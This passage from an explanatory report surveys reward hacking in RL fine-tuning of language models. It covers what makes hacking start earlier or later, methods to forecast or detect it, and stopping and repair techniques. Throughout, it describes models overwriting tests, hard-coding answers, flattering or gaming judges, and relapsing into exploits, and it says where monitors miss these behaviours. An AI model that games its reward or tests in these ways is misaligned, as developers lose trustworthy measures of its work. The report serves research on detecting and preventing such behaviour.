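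More rollouts per problem could also make the onset earlier because, as the researchers point out, a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. If 0.09% of rollouts are hacks, the chance of at least one hack is about 21% in 256 rollouts and about 60% in 1,024.

Group normalization may strengthen this effect. In a group of G rollouts where one hacks and the rest fail, the hack's advantage is √(G − 1). The update averages over the group, so the hack contributes about 1/√G, but a group of G is G times as likely as a single rollout to contain a rare hack. The expected push toward hacking therefore grows roughly with √G, doubling when G rises from 16 to 64. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the push would barely change with G.

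If the doubled push halved the number of steps before onset, the run would still generate twice as many rollouts before onset, because each step has four times as many.

Learning rate also had a large effect. One of the eight test recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model used a rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007. This is the recipe mentioned earlier with a prediction error of exactly zero, so probably none of its runs reached t50. Slower training alone could explain that. Runs of the larger model lasted about 193 steps on average. If training slowed in proportion to the learning rate, which was three sevenths of the usual rate, any onset that would normally come after about step 83 would fall beyond the end of the run. Honest learning would slow as well, so a later onset in steps would not necessarily give the developer a better model.

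The learning rate can also change the outcome of a run. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, a wrong answer accepted on every problem increased its share of accepted answers by about 3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001, which is within the margin of error, and by 60 points at 0.003. Wrong answers that were each accepted on only one problem became rarer at both rates.

### Why a higher initial hack rate can mean a later onset

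Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher hack rate before training could take substantially longer to reach t50. This seems to conflict with the keyword experiments, where more common words generally took over sooner, and with the fine-tuning experiment of Khalifa and colleagues, where models that had seen a larger share of hacks tended to start hacking earlier.

Those two experiments each changed one main factor and kept the model and training settings the same. Policies with different initial hack rates can also differ in how often they succeed honestly and how quickly they learn. The approximate delay under plain policy gradient, from the section on why true reward falls late, shows how this can reverse the order. It is proportional to

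1 / (p₀ × (1 − a)),

where p₀ is the initial hack rate and a is the honest success rate. Suppose one policy hacks 0.2% of the time and succeeds honestly 80% of the time, while another hacks 0.1% of the time and succeeds 20% of the time. The formula gives 2,500 for the first policy and 1,250 for the second. The policy that starts with twice as many hacks takes twice as long to be dominated by them.

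The initial hack rate in the test-overwriting runs includes failed attempts, which earn no reward for passing the tests. Training may reduce these failed attempts at first, as it did for Phi-4-mini and Llama. A high initial rate therefore predicts an early onset only if the hacks succeed and the policies are otherwise similar.

### Correlations and larger models

Researchers deliberately varied the scoring rules, correct-reward caps, problem order, number of rollouts and learning rate, so differences larger than the variation between seeds reflect a causal effect in those setups. Other evidence is consistent with the competition account but doesn't test it. Khalifa and colleagues observed that hacking rose sharply as true reward leveled off in two models and as true reward dropped in two others. A plateau could have allowed hacking to increase. But hacks that replace correct answers also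 lower true reward, so the drop may have been a result of hacking rather than its cause.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five existing models on three puzzle games, and most of the models cheated more often at harder levels. The test involved no training on those games, so the result shows that difficulty affects how often a model hacks, but not when hacking would emerge in training.

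The experiments that changed settings directly and measured onset used language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They support some general expectations about whether a setting makes onset earlier or later, especially the expectation that training reinforces an exploit more strongly when honest reward is scarce. The arithmetic behind that expectation applies at any model size, but the number of training steps before onset depends on the model and setup, and the relative importance of each setting might too.

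The evidence for larger models is less controlled. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models, especially the more capable ones, hacked more consistently after a switch to harder programming problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. But the researchers also made other changes to produce hacking, such as using larger groups of rollouts, so the separate effect of harder problems is unknown. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and then stopped, so hack rates can rise and fall in larger models too.

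Model family can matter as much as size. When models knew the exploits only from earlier fine-tuning on documents, both Olmo models that Golechha and colleagues trained learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. EleutherAI had found GPT-OSS more prone to hacking than Qwen3 after fine-tuning on examples. A family's behavior in one setup is therefore a weak guide to its behavior in another.

Difficulty also depends on the model. A larger policy may routinely solve problems that a 3-billion-parameter policy almost never solves, so the same training set can give the larger policy plenty of honest reward and the smaller one too little. To apply these findings to a new model, a developer would need to measure its honest success rate on each problem, using tests that the model cannot overwrite.

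## Predicting the onset before it happens

Hacking tends to start earlier with larger groups of rollouts, a higher learning rate or scarce reward for honest solutions, but a developer can't tell from these tendencies when it will take over in a particular run. Researchers have tried to predict this before training starts, during a run from its checkpoints, and from the logs of finished runs.

A forecast is most useful when developers know about a loophole but can't close it. Deng and colleagues say this happens because complex training environments are hard to repair completely and because penalizing the hacks a monitor catches can teach the policy to hide them. A developer who expects hacking to dominate by step 150 can choose other settings or plan a shorter run.

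### Simulating a run before training

SimHack, which Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. For every programming problem in the training set, the table holds the probability that a response is correct, a hack or something else. To fill it in, they sampled 1,024 responses to each problem from the untrained model. A simulated run then repeats four operations:

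1. Select the problems that the planned training recipe would use at this step.
2. Draw the planned number of rollouts for each problem at random from its current probabilities.
3. Compute each rollout's advantage within its group, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch.

Only the update rule has to come from real runs. SimHack stores the probabilities of correct responses and hacks as log-odds relative to the "other" category, and training adds an offset Δ to each starting value. Apart from some smoothing, each step changes Δ by

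learning rate × (A × Δ + b).

The term b directly makes a behavior more or less common, while A strengthens or weakens the changes that training has already made. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn, so a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. With 992 problems and two behaviors, a full table of these influences would need almost four million entries. SimHack instead gives each problem-behavior pair a few numbers for the influence it exerts and a few for the influence it receives. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to make the simulated probabilities match the behavior recorded in real runs.

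The simulator can reproduce sudden takeovers by hacks because it works in log-odds. Suppose 30% of responses to a problem are correct at first and 0.1% are hacks. If only the offset for hacks changes, an offset of 3 raises the hack rate to 2%, an offset of 6 to 29% and an offset of 7 to 52%.

The simulator draws rollouts at random, so t50, the first step at which half of the rollouts are hacks, varies between simulations of the same recipe. The forecast is the distribution of t50 over 100 simulations.

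In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe, and used it to predict the median t50 of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. For comparison, they also estimated each median by running the recipe five times. The table gives each method's average error relative to the median of five other real runs.

| Recipe for the larger model | SimHack | Five real runs |
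|---|---|---|
| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

Without the lower learning rate, whose runs probably never reached t50, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

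A simulation can predict the onset more accurately than real runs here because the median of five runs is noisy. The median used for scoring is equally noisy, which affects both methods, but the simulator adds little noise of its own. Even if the simulator predicted the true median perfectly, the five-run estimate's error would be only about 1.4 times as large as the simulator's. The observed ratio is about 2, so luck or a skewed distribution of onsets probably contributed.

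SimHack was also better at ordering the recipes from earliest to latest onset, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for five real runs. This ordering is accurate enough to discard the riskiest recipes, even if the predicted onset steps are somewhat wrong.

A cautious developer would care more about the step by which a fifth of runs reach t50 than about the median. Deng and colleagues scored forecasts of this step with a loss that penalizes being too late four times as heavily as being too early. The simulator's average loss was 7.9%, barely better than the 8.3% from five real runs. With 32 rollouts per problem, the simulator's loss was much worse, at 14.4% compared with 3.8% from the real runs.

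The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at about 49 GPU-hours each. But estimating the starting probabilities also required about a million responses from the larger model, roughly as many as 20 full training runs would generate. Sampling takes less compute than training, and the same samples can be reused for every recipe for that model, but the method saves compute only when a developer wants to compare many recipes.

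Deng and colleagues designed several orders of the training problems by hand to delay hacking, kept the four that looked best in simulation, and trained real models on them. On average, t50 came 96.6% later than with four standard orders, nearly doubling the time before hacking dominated. Before t50, the share of correct responses without hacking was only 4.7% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 30.0% to 31.4%.

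They describe the extra time as training "without hacking", but up to half of the rollouts can be hacks before t50. They also did not train models on the designs the simulator rejected, so some of the delay may come from the researchers' own ideas about good orders rather than from the simulator's choice among them.

The fitted numbers can also help identify problems from which hacking is likely to spread. One high-ranking program returned stored answers for three specific inputs and zero for everything else. Another reversed every string it received, which looks more like a wrong solution than deliberate hard-coding. The retraining experiments tested new orders without removing such problems, so they don't show whether removing them would delay the onset.

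SimHack's forecasts work only within a fixed pool of problems, because its parameters are fitted separately to each problem. They also require a detector that labels hacks reliably and reference runs in which the exploit appeared. If the detector misses a variant of the hack, the simulator will misjudge how it spreads. Most of the evidence comes from a single loophole.

### Asking checkpoints about known hacks

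Once training has started, a developer can check whether the policy recognizes an exploit before it uses it often. Beigi and colleagues tested this in their coding run with a 14-billion-parameter model. They showed each checkpoint programming tasks with finished solutions and asked three questions about each:

- Does this solution solve the task?
- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Is there a specific way it could pass those tests and still fail the task?

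Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The solutions were the same at every checkpoint, so changes in the scores came from the policy. Beigi and colleagues call the ability behind these answers PRIME (unrelated to the company Prime Intellect).

Answers about correctness crossed a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, answers about the tests crossed it at step 47, and answers about the exploit crossed it at step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. The researchers conclude that the policy first learns to assess a solution, then to predict the tests, and finally to reason about exploits.

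The evidence for the first stage is weaker than it seems. Scorers are told to reward a clear, well-reasoned verdict on whether the solution works, but they don't check the verdict against the complete tests. At step 40, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of the hacks it saw as correct and recognized only 11% as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and recognized 74% as wrong. The rise at step 27 may therefore mean that the model had begun to answer more explicitly, not that it could tell hacks from correct programs.

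To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues combined the three scores into one number, the share of known hacks for which all three answers score at least 4. This share passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. They call the 0.35 threshold "descriptive" and report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. But someone monitoring a new run has to choose a threshold in advance, and that choice affects how early the warning comes. A threshold of 0.55 gave about 20 steps of warning, and 0.15 gave more than 60. A threshold of 0.15 would be of little use, though, because an honest model also scores about 0.15.

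The 40-step lead also depends on defining onset as a hack rate of 25%. True reward in this run peaked near step 100, so an alarm at step 124 would have come too late to stop training at the best checkpoint. It could still have warned the developer before outright hacks became common.

The combined score also helped to separate checkpoints with similar current hack rates. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and looked at the average hack rate 20 steps later:

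| Combined score now | Hack rate now below 5% | 5–15% | 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A checkpoint with almost no hacking but a high score was followed by more hacking than one that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score. However, the score rises during training, so among checkpoints with little hacking, those with high scores tend to come later. The step number alone might therefore predict part of this difference. Beigi and colleagues compared their forecast with the current hack rate, but not with the step number.

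The score measures whether a model can explain an exploit, not whether it will use one. When the researchers switched a hacking policy to the gold evaluator as its reward, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed near 0.73, so an alarm based on the score would have kept sounding. The lead was also sometimes shorter than 40 steps. After the researchers blocked two of the three exploits for a policy that already hacked, its answers about the remaining exploit improved only 12 to 17 steps before it used that exploit more.

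Asking the policy questions directly revealed more of its understanding of exploits than reading its written reasoning during training, which left out about a third of what the questions brought out.

Beigi and colleagues found even earlier signs inside the network. For each question, they compared the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading the prompt) between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The difference gave a direction along which they measured every checkpoint. These measurements rose at about steps 22, 43 and 96, a few steps before the change appeared in the answers. But the directions came from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had become dominant, so they could not have provided a warning during that run.

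The directions did carry over to types of exploit left out when the researchers built them, separating high-scoring from low-scoring answers with an AUC between 0.81 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that a probe may generalize to new exploits, but it doesn't test whether the probe can predict their onset. All these results come from programming tasks with automatic tests and three known exploits.

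### Estimating the rate of rare exploits

Another approach is to estimate how likely an exploit is while it is still too rare to find by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which draws responses from an altered model that hacks more often and then corrects for the alteration. Each exploit found this way counts with the weight

p / q,

where p is the probability that the policy would begin its reasoning in the same way, and q is the probability that the altered model would. If the altered model uses a certain opening 10% of the time and the policy uses it once in a million responses, each exploit that follows that opening counts as only 1/100,000 of an exploit.

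To find suitable openings, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on problems paired with exploits but no reasoning. The copy then wrote its own reasoning before exploiting a problem. The researchers started the original model's response with the first few words of this reasoning and let the model continue. These openings led to more exploits than openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the original model was more likely to produce them itself.

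The researchers tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B, which they trained on examples of exploits with supervised fine-tuning instead of RL. At the first checkpoint, the estimated exploit rate was 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose by half. At checkpoint 76, the measured rate was 35%, but the estimate was 140%, which is impossible for a rate.

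Because of such errors, the estimate can't be used to certify a run as safe. In a run with 50,000 rollouts, an estimated rate of 3 in a billion would make even one exploit very unlikely, but the measured rate would produce about 15. The measured rate is also uncertain, since the sample at the first checkpoint contained only two exploits.

The underestimates likely arose because early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits came after reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%. The altered model's openings contained reasoning about exploits, so they missed the most common early route to an exploit.

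Changes in the estimate were more informative than its level. EleutherAI fitted a line to each exploit's estimates at the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit's rate would ever exceed 10%. The AUC was 0.90 with the earliest data and 1.00 with data up to about checkpoint 14. The average exploit rate did not pass 10% until after checkpoint 44, at least 30 training steps after the prediction.

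This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Of the ten cases in which an exploit did not become common, eight came from models that had never trained on exploits. A developer would need to distinguish between exploits within a single RL run, and only two of the ten cases resemble that. The method is also limited to predicting whether an exploit will become common, not at which step.

### Stress tests and outlier measures

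When a language model judges the responses, a developer can test whether the judge's scores depend on presentation more than on content. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, produce five versions of a response with a different format and the same content, and five with different content and the same format. They measure how far the score drops on average for each kind of change and calculate

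G = format drop / (format drop + content drop + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They flag responses with G above 0.6.

In one of their examples, a clear summary lost 0.08 points when the format changed and 0.15 when the content changed, so G is 0.35. A repetitive response full of bullet points lost 0.31 points when the format changed but gained 0.12 when the content changed. Its G is about 1.6, even though they define G as a number between 0 and 1. The formula becomes unreliable when the two drops have opposite signs, because they can nearly cancel in the denominator.

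Akter and colleagues combined this test with a check for invalid reasoning and a tracker of how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings. In runs of ten checkpoints, the combined system gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before the rate at which people preferred the trained model's responses fell below half.

The stress test probably did not produce this lead. In the two cases described in detail, the correlation tracker, not the stress test, raised the alarm. It did so at checkpoints 3 and 4, but the protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms then. The tracker also needs human ratings of new responses, and a developer who has those could use them to estimate true reward directly.

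The system wrongly flagged 6.2% of responses at its standard settings, but the false-alarm rate for a whole run can be higher. Akter and colleagues propose intervening when more than 10% of a batch is flagged. A batch of 50 independent responses, none of which games the judge, would cross that threshold about 9% of the time. With one such batch at each of the five checkpoints after calibration, more than a third of runs would have at least one false alarm.

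The stress test also misses most exploits that don't depend on format. On its own, it caught only 12% to 18% of responses with confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations, while the correlation tracker caught about 70%.

A learned reward model allows a different kind of check. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers, z, that keeps mainly what matters for predicting human preferences. Responses from the model before RL form a cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response from this cloud is

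D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

This distance accounts for the cloud's shape, so a given deviation counts for more in directions where the original responses vary little. If the cloud follows a normal distribution, a chi-squared test gives the probability of a distance at least this large. Miao and colleagues flag responses for which this probability is below 1%. With only two numbers per response, the cut-off would be D² = 9.2, or about three standard deviations from the center. They use the share of flagged responses to measure how severe the hacking is, and also propose it as a signal for stopping training.

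Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as hacks were clear outliers, while ordinary responses after RL stayed close to those from before RL. The method therefore needs no list of known exploits. However, better answers could also be outliers, and the method would miss a hack that the reward model represents like an ordinary good answer. Unlike the questions about known hacks, the measure detects hacking in current outputs rather than forecasting it.

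### Finding the onset in finished logs

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that looks for the onset in the logs of a completed run. The agent sees the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the planted bias or the score without the bonus. It typically samples responses from across the run and looks for a feature that becomes more common. It can then write programs to count that feature and look more closely at the steps around the start of the increase.

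The agent was compared with a simpler monitor that used the same language model. The monitor examines three responses, including their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It judges each step separately and cannot choose where to look next.

| Task and planted bias | Reference onset | Agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, friendly tone | 68 | 75 | No alarm |
| Medical questions, certain words | 91 | 86 | No alarm |
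| Instruction following, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instruction following, three-part format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical questions, self-praise | 460 | 454 | No alarm |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps over the six runs, and 82 of those come from the slow-spreading three-part format. Predicting the same step for every run would have given a total error of at least 964 steps. The fixed monitor missed three runs and was off by a total of 217 steps on the others. A second version that also received the scores missed the same three runs and had a total error of 300 steps.

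The agent cost about five cents per run, but it did not always identify the right cause. In the friendly-tone run, it gave a nearly correct onset but attributed the hacking to padding with comments about the response itself. With a different underlying model, it dated the onset of self-praise on medical questions to within one step but described the self-praise as a format template.

All six test runs contained hacking, so we can't tell from the results how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues had two runs without hacking that would have provided a first check, but they left them out of this test.

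The agent works after the fact, when it can see late responses in which the shortcut is obvious and trace the shortcut back to its beginning. In the run with an onset at step 91, someone using the agent at step 100 would have only about ten steps of hacked responses, and the published test does not cover that situation.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Information needed | Lead time | False alarms | Tested on unknown exploits? |
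|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | Labeled runs on the same problems and samples from the starting model | Forecast before training | No rate reported | No |
| Questions about known hacks (PRIME) | Checkpoints, examples of hacks and two models as scorers | About 40 steps before a 25% hack rate | No rate reported | Not for onset; the activation measures carried over to new exploit types |
| Importance sampling | Checkpoints and examples of exploits | At least 30 steps of supervised training | Perfect separation from ten negative cases, eight of them easy | No, the altered model had trained on the exploits |
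| Stress tests with correlation tracking | The judge, altered responses and human ratings | Median of three checkpoints out of ten | 6.2% of responses | Partly; the stress test alone missed most exploits unrelated to format |
| Outlier measure | A specially trained reward model and responses from before RL | None; measures current hacking | About 1% of original responses, by design | Yes, it uses no list of exploits |
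| Log-reading agent | Complete logs with responses and scores | None; works after the fact | Unknown; every test run contained hacking | Yes, on planted biases that the agent was not told about |
| Fixed monitor | Sampled responses and reasoning | None in this test | Unknown; every test run contained hacking | Yes, but it missed three of six |

SimHack, the PRIME questions and importance sampling all need examples of the exploit they are meant to forecast. A developer in a new environment may have none. After a first hacked run, a log-reading agent could help the developer identify the exploit and collect examples for forecasting it in later runs. None of these studies tested that combination, and it would give no warning in the first run.

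## Stopping in time, and what happens after the onset

A fine-tuning run doesn't have to end at exactly the right step if the developer saves checkpoints and can tell which one is best. Stopping late then costs compute but no quality, because the developer can return to the checkpoint from the turning point. Stopping early gives up the improvement that more training would have brought. At each evaluation, it is worth continuing if

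chance of a new best checkpoint × average gain if there is one > cost of training until the next evaluation,

with both sides in the same units, such as money. Late stopping costs more when rollouts can affect real systems. Loading an earlier checkpoint would not have undone the crash that OpenAI's models caused in an internal system during training.

An alarm based on the hack rate can easily come too late. In Beigi and colleagues' coding run, true reward peaked near step 100, but the hack rate did not meet the 25% criterion until about step 164. By then, a developer who kept only the last few checkpoints to save disk space would have deleted the best one.

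### A stopping rule with patience

A more workable rule uses true reward directly. At regular intervals, the gold evaluator scores the policy's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest score so far and stops training after a set number of evaluations in a row without a new best. This number is called the patience.

In the invented run from the section on noisy curves, a patience of one would end training at step 100 and keep the checkpoint from step 80, which scored 0.42. A patience of two would end it at step 160, and a patience of three at step 180. Both would keep the checkpoint from step 120, which scored 0.44.

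*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared hardware. The rule stops a run after two consecutive declines in the held-out score. In the invented run, it would not stop training until step 220, because small rises and ties keep resetting the count. Counting evaluations since the best score avoids this problem.

The rule was tested only on simulated curves. In 60% of the simulated RL runs, the hacking runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the planned length and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, the score rose throughout, apart from noise. The rule caught 99.3% of the hacking runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped were hacking runs.

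The reported false-alarm rate was 1.5%, but the true rate for healthy RL runs is probably a little higher. A comparison rule that stopped every RL run at a fixed point had a reported false-alarm rate of only 64.5%, so the healthy jobs must include other kinds of fine-tuning, which that rule did not stop. Among healthy RL runs, the rate for two declines would then be about 2.3%.

Noise made the rule less reliable. With a standard error of 0.05, which corresponds to about 100 pass-or-fail prompts, the rule caught 89% of the hacking runs, and the reported false-alarm rate rose to 7.2%. Smaller falls would be harder to catch, such as the one in the medical run of Yang and colleagues, where the stronger judge's score fell by only about 3 points.

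The right patience also depends on how often one evaluates. Zhang and colleagues evaluated RL runs every 15% of their planned length, so at most three or four evaluations could follow the peak. Requiring two declines stopped 93 of 200 jobs, while requiring four declines stopped only 2. Evaluating every 5% raised the compute saved from 9.9% to 24.1%, and evaluating every 30% reduced it to 0.7%. But the score changes less between closely spaced evaluations, so noise can more easily hide a real decline or create a false one.

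### The cost in labels

The number of gold labels needed depends mostly on how small a fall the developer wants to detect. Suppose true reward is the share of answers that pass, and it falls from 0.49 to 0.44. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.49 × 0.51 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

independent labels. Ten evaluations would take 15,600. That costs little if the gold evaluator is a set of hidden tests, but a great deal if it is a panel of doctors.

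Detecting a fall half as large, 0.025, takes about 6,260 labels per checkpoint. Detecting a fall from 0.49 to 0.12, the level at which the coding run ended, takes only about 20. A developer with few labels will therefore notice hacking only after true reward has fallen considerably.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can save many labels, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Suppose 10% of prompts go from a correct to an incorrect answer and 5% go the other way. The fall is still 5 points, but about 460 prompts are enough to detect it. The saving is smaller if the policy often answers the same prompt differently even without further training.

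### Repeated checks and repeated selection

Each check is another chance for a false alarm. The test above gives a false result for an unchanged policy 5% of the time, and half of those results are apparent falls, so the false alarm rate is 2.5% per check. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22%. Keeping the total near 2.5% would require a stricter threshold at each check and about 2,640 labels per checkpoint.

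A solution that takes less compute is to test both checkpoints again on fresh prompts, but only after an alarm. An unchanged policy then has less than a 1% chance of failing both tests at any of the ten checks. But a real fall of 5 points shows up in both tests only 64% of the time, so training may continue until a later check.

The rule of two consecutive declines is especially prone to false alarms on a plateau. Three equally good checkpoints will score in descending order one time in six, and ten evaluations of such checkpoints have a 77% chance of including two consecutive declines. Stopping on a false alarm does little harm if the policy has stopped improving, but a lot if it is still improving too slowly for the evaluation to detect. The healthy runs in Zhang and colleagues' simulation kept rising, so the false-alarm rate from that simulation doesn't cover long plateaus.

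The highest point of a noisy curve overestimates the peak. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest measured score exceeds their true quality by about 1.5 standard errors on average. This excess is 2 points with 1,560 labels and nearly 8 points with 100.

Repeated selection can also make the gold evaluator's scores less reliable. A developer who uses the same prompts to choose among many checkpoints, learning rates and reward designs will gradually favor policies that happen to suit those prompts. If the evaluator has a systematic flaw, selection will also favor policies that exploit it. This pressure is much weaker than training on the score, but it grows with the number of comparisons. A separate set of prompts, used only once for the final choice, solves the problem of overfitting to the prompts, but a systematic flaw requires a different evaluator.

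### Stopping when outliers appear

Reward-model outliers can be used to decide when to stop training, without new gold labels during the run. Miao and colleagues found that the share of outlier responses, their warning measure from the previous section, stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. They stopped training Llama 2 7B based on this measure. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy did better than both one trained without early stopping and one trained with a KL penalty.

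This is promising, but the comparison covers one model and one judge. The signal also depends on a specially trained reward model. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation of responses did not reliably correspond to hacks, so a developer who trains against an ordinary reward model would need a second, specially trained one for monitoring.

An earlier version of this work, *InfoRM* (2024), gives a precise stopping rule for an older outlier index. Training stops if, at any evaluation, the size of the latest change in the index is more than 10 times the average size of all earlier changes. This detects a sudden jump but can miss gradual hacking. If the index rises by the same amount at every evaluation, each change equals the average, so the rule never stops training no matter how high the index climbs.

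### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that, under certain assumptions, provably prevents true reward from falling. The paper describes a policy by its occupancy measure, η, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Total reward is the sum of each entry in η times the reward for that action in that state. Training moves η through a region whose flat boundaries mark the limits of what any policy can do.

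At first, η can move straight in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. If the angle θ between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°, this also raises true reward. When η hits a wall, it has to turn and follow it, and proxy reward then rises more slowly per unit of distance. After enough turns, continuing along the path may lower true reward while still raising proxy reward.

The rule is to stop before the first step for which

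(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved by η) < sin(θ) × ‖R‖,

where ‖R‖ is the largest possible gain per unit of distance. If the two rewards differ by at most 30°, training should stop when the proxy gains less than half as much per unit of distance as it would on a direct path. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within 30° of the proxy would fall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds and other small simulated environments. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every one of these falls, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. Much of that loss was probably unnecessary, since most cases had no fall to prevent.

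Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. Every possible piece of unfinished text is a separate state, so a developer could only estimate η roughly from rollouts. The developer also needs an upper bound on θ. If that bound is too low, the guarantee fails and true reward can fall as far as it would without the rule. Gold labels can help estimate θ, but a developer who has them can also track true reward directly.

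### Training a hacking policy to stop

Beigi and colleagues tested whether a policy that already hacks can be repaired. At about step 180, when 40% of rollouts were hacks, they copied the policy and trained the copy on the gold reward. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, they switched back to the flawed proxy, and the hack rate reached the 25% criterion again in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

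The comparison with 164 steps may overstate how unusual the relapse was, because those steps include the time the original policy took to find the exploits. In that run, the hack rate rose mainly after about step 140. If it was still near 3% then, the first climb from 3% to 25% took about 24 steps, almost the same as the second. The repaired policy may have relapsed quickly mostly because a 3% hack rate left plenty of exploits for training to reinforce. Its answers to direct questions also showed that it still understood the exploits.

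A developer could restart from either the repaired policy or a clean checkpoint from before the onset. In the original run, true reward peaked at step 100, and the policy met the 25% criterion 64 steps later. If a restart from the step-100 checkpoint followed the same course, hacking would take about three times as long to become common as it did with the repaired policy. Restarting there also avoids training on the gold reward, which requires a gold score for every rollout. The earlier checkpoint is the better choice unless the repaired policy has learned something valuable since step 100.

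An earlier checkpoint is also safer if the developer has fixed only some of the loopholes. In other copies of the hacking policy, Beigi and colleagues blocked two of the three known exploits. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of rollouts used the remaining exploit, depending on which one was left open. A clean policy might eventually find the same loophole, but it would not start with a learned tendency to search for one. These results come from a single model with planted exploits.

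### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use gold labels to change the direction of training rather than to decide when to stop. They audit responses accepted by the flawed checker to see which are correct, and use the results to estimate h, the change in the model's weights that would increase hacking fastest. Subtracting h from each update makes hacks rarer, but it can also make correct answers rarer because both depend on the same weights.

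To avoid this, they remove the part of h that affects how often the checker accepts responses. If g is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, the correction is to subtract a multiple of

v = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) × g.

For example, if g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), then v = (0, 0.8). For a small enough step, subtracting v leaves acceptance unchanged. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so if the correction reduces hacks, correct answers increase by the same amount. This assumes the checker never rejects a correct answer.

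They tested the correction on their half-billion-parameter model that learned to replace digits. The table gives averages over five seeds after 20 rounds of training:

| Training | Share of accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With v subtracted | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With v subtracted | One quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
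| With h subtracted | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With h subtracted | One quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Removing the part of h that affects acceptance did not improve the final result, but it helped earlier in training. After five rounds with full auditing, 85% of answers were correct with v and 66% with h.

Auditing a quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. That is far fewer than the 1,560 labels per checkpoint needed to detect a 5-point fall. But hacks made up more than half of the accepted responses at the start, so the audits found them easily. If only one accepted response in 1,000 were a hack, 72 audits would have about a 7% chance of finding any. The model had also learned correct solutions from examples beforehand, so the correction had good behavior to reinforce.

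Selecting responses for audit at random also matters. In a smaller experiment with a neural network, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed set of responses throughout training. When the set covered only a small fraction of the hacks, the final hack rate stayed high.

Once audits steer training, their errors become part of the training signal, and the policy can learn to exploit those errors. The audit evaluator is then no longer a gold evaluator, so the developer needs a separate one to measure true reward.

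### Delaying hacking and preventing it

Stopping early avoids the fall in true reward, but the next run can still exploit the loophole. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty can have a similar effect to stopping early, and a lower learning rate may only make the same process take more steps. A delay is useful only if the policy improves at the task in the meantime. For example, the problem orders that Deng and colleagues selected delayed t50 far more than they improved the policy before t50.

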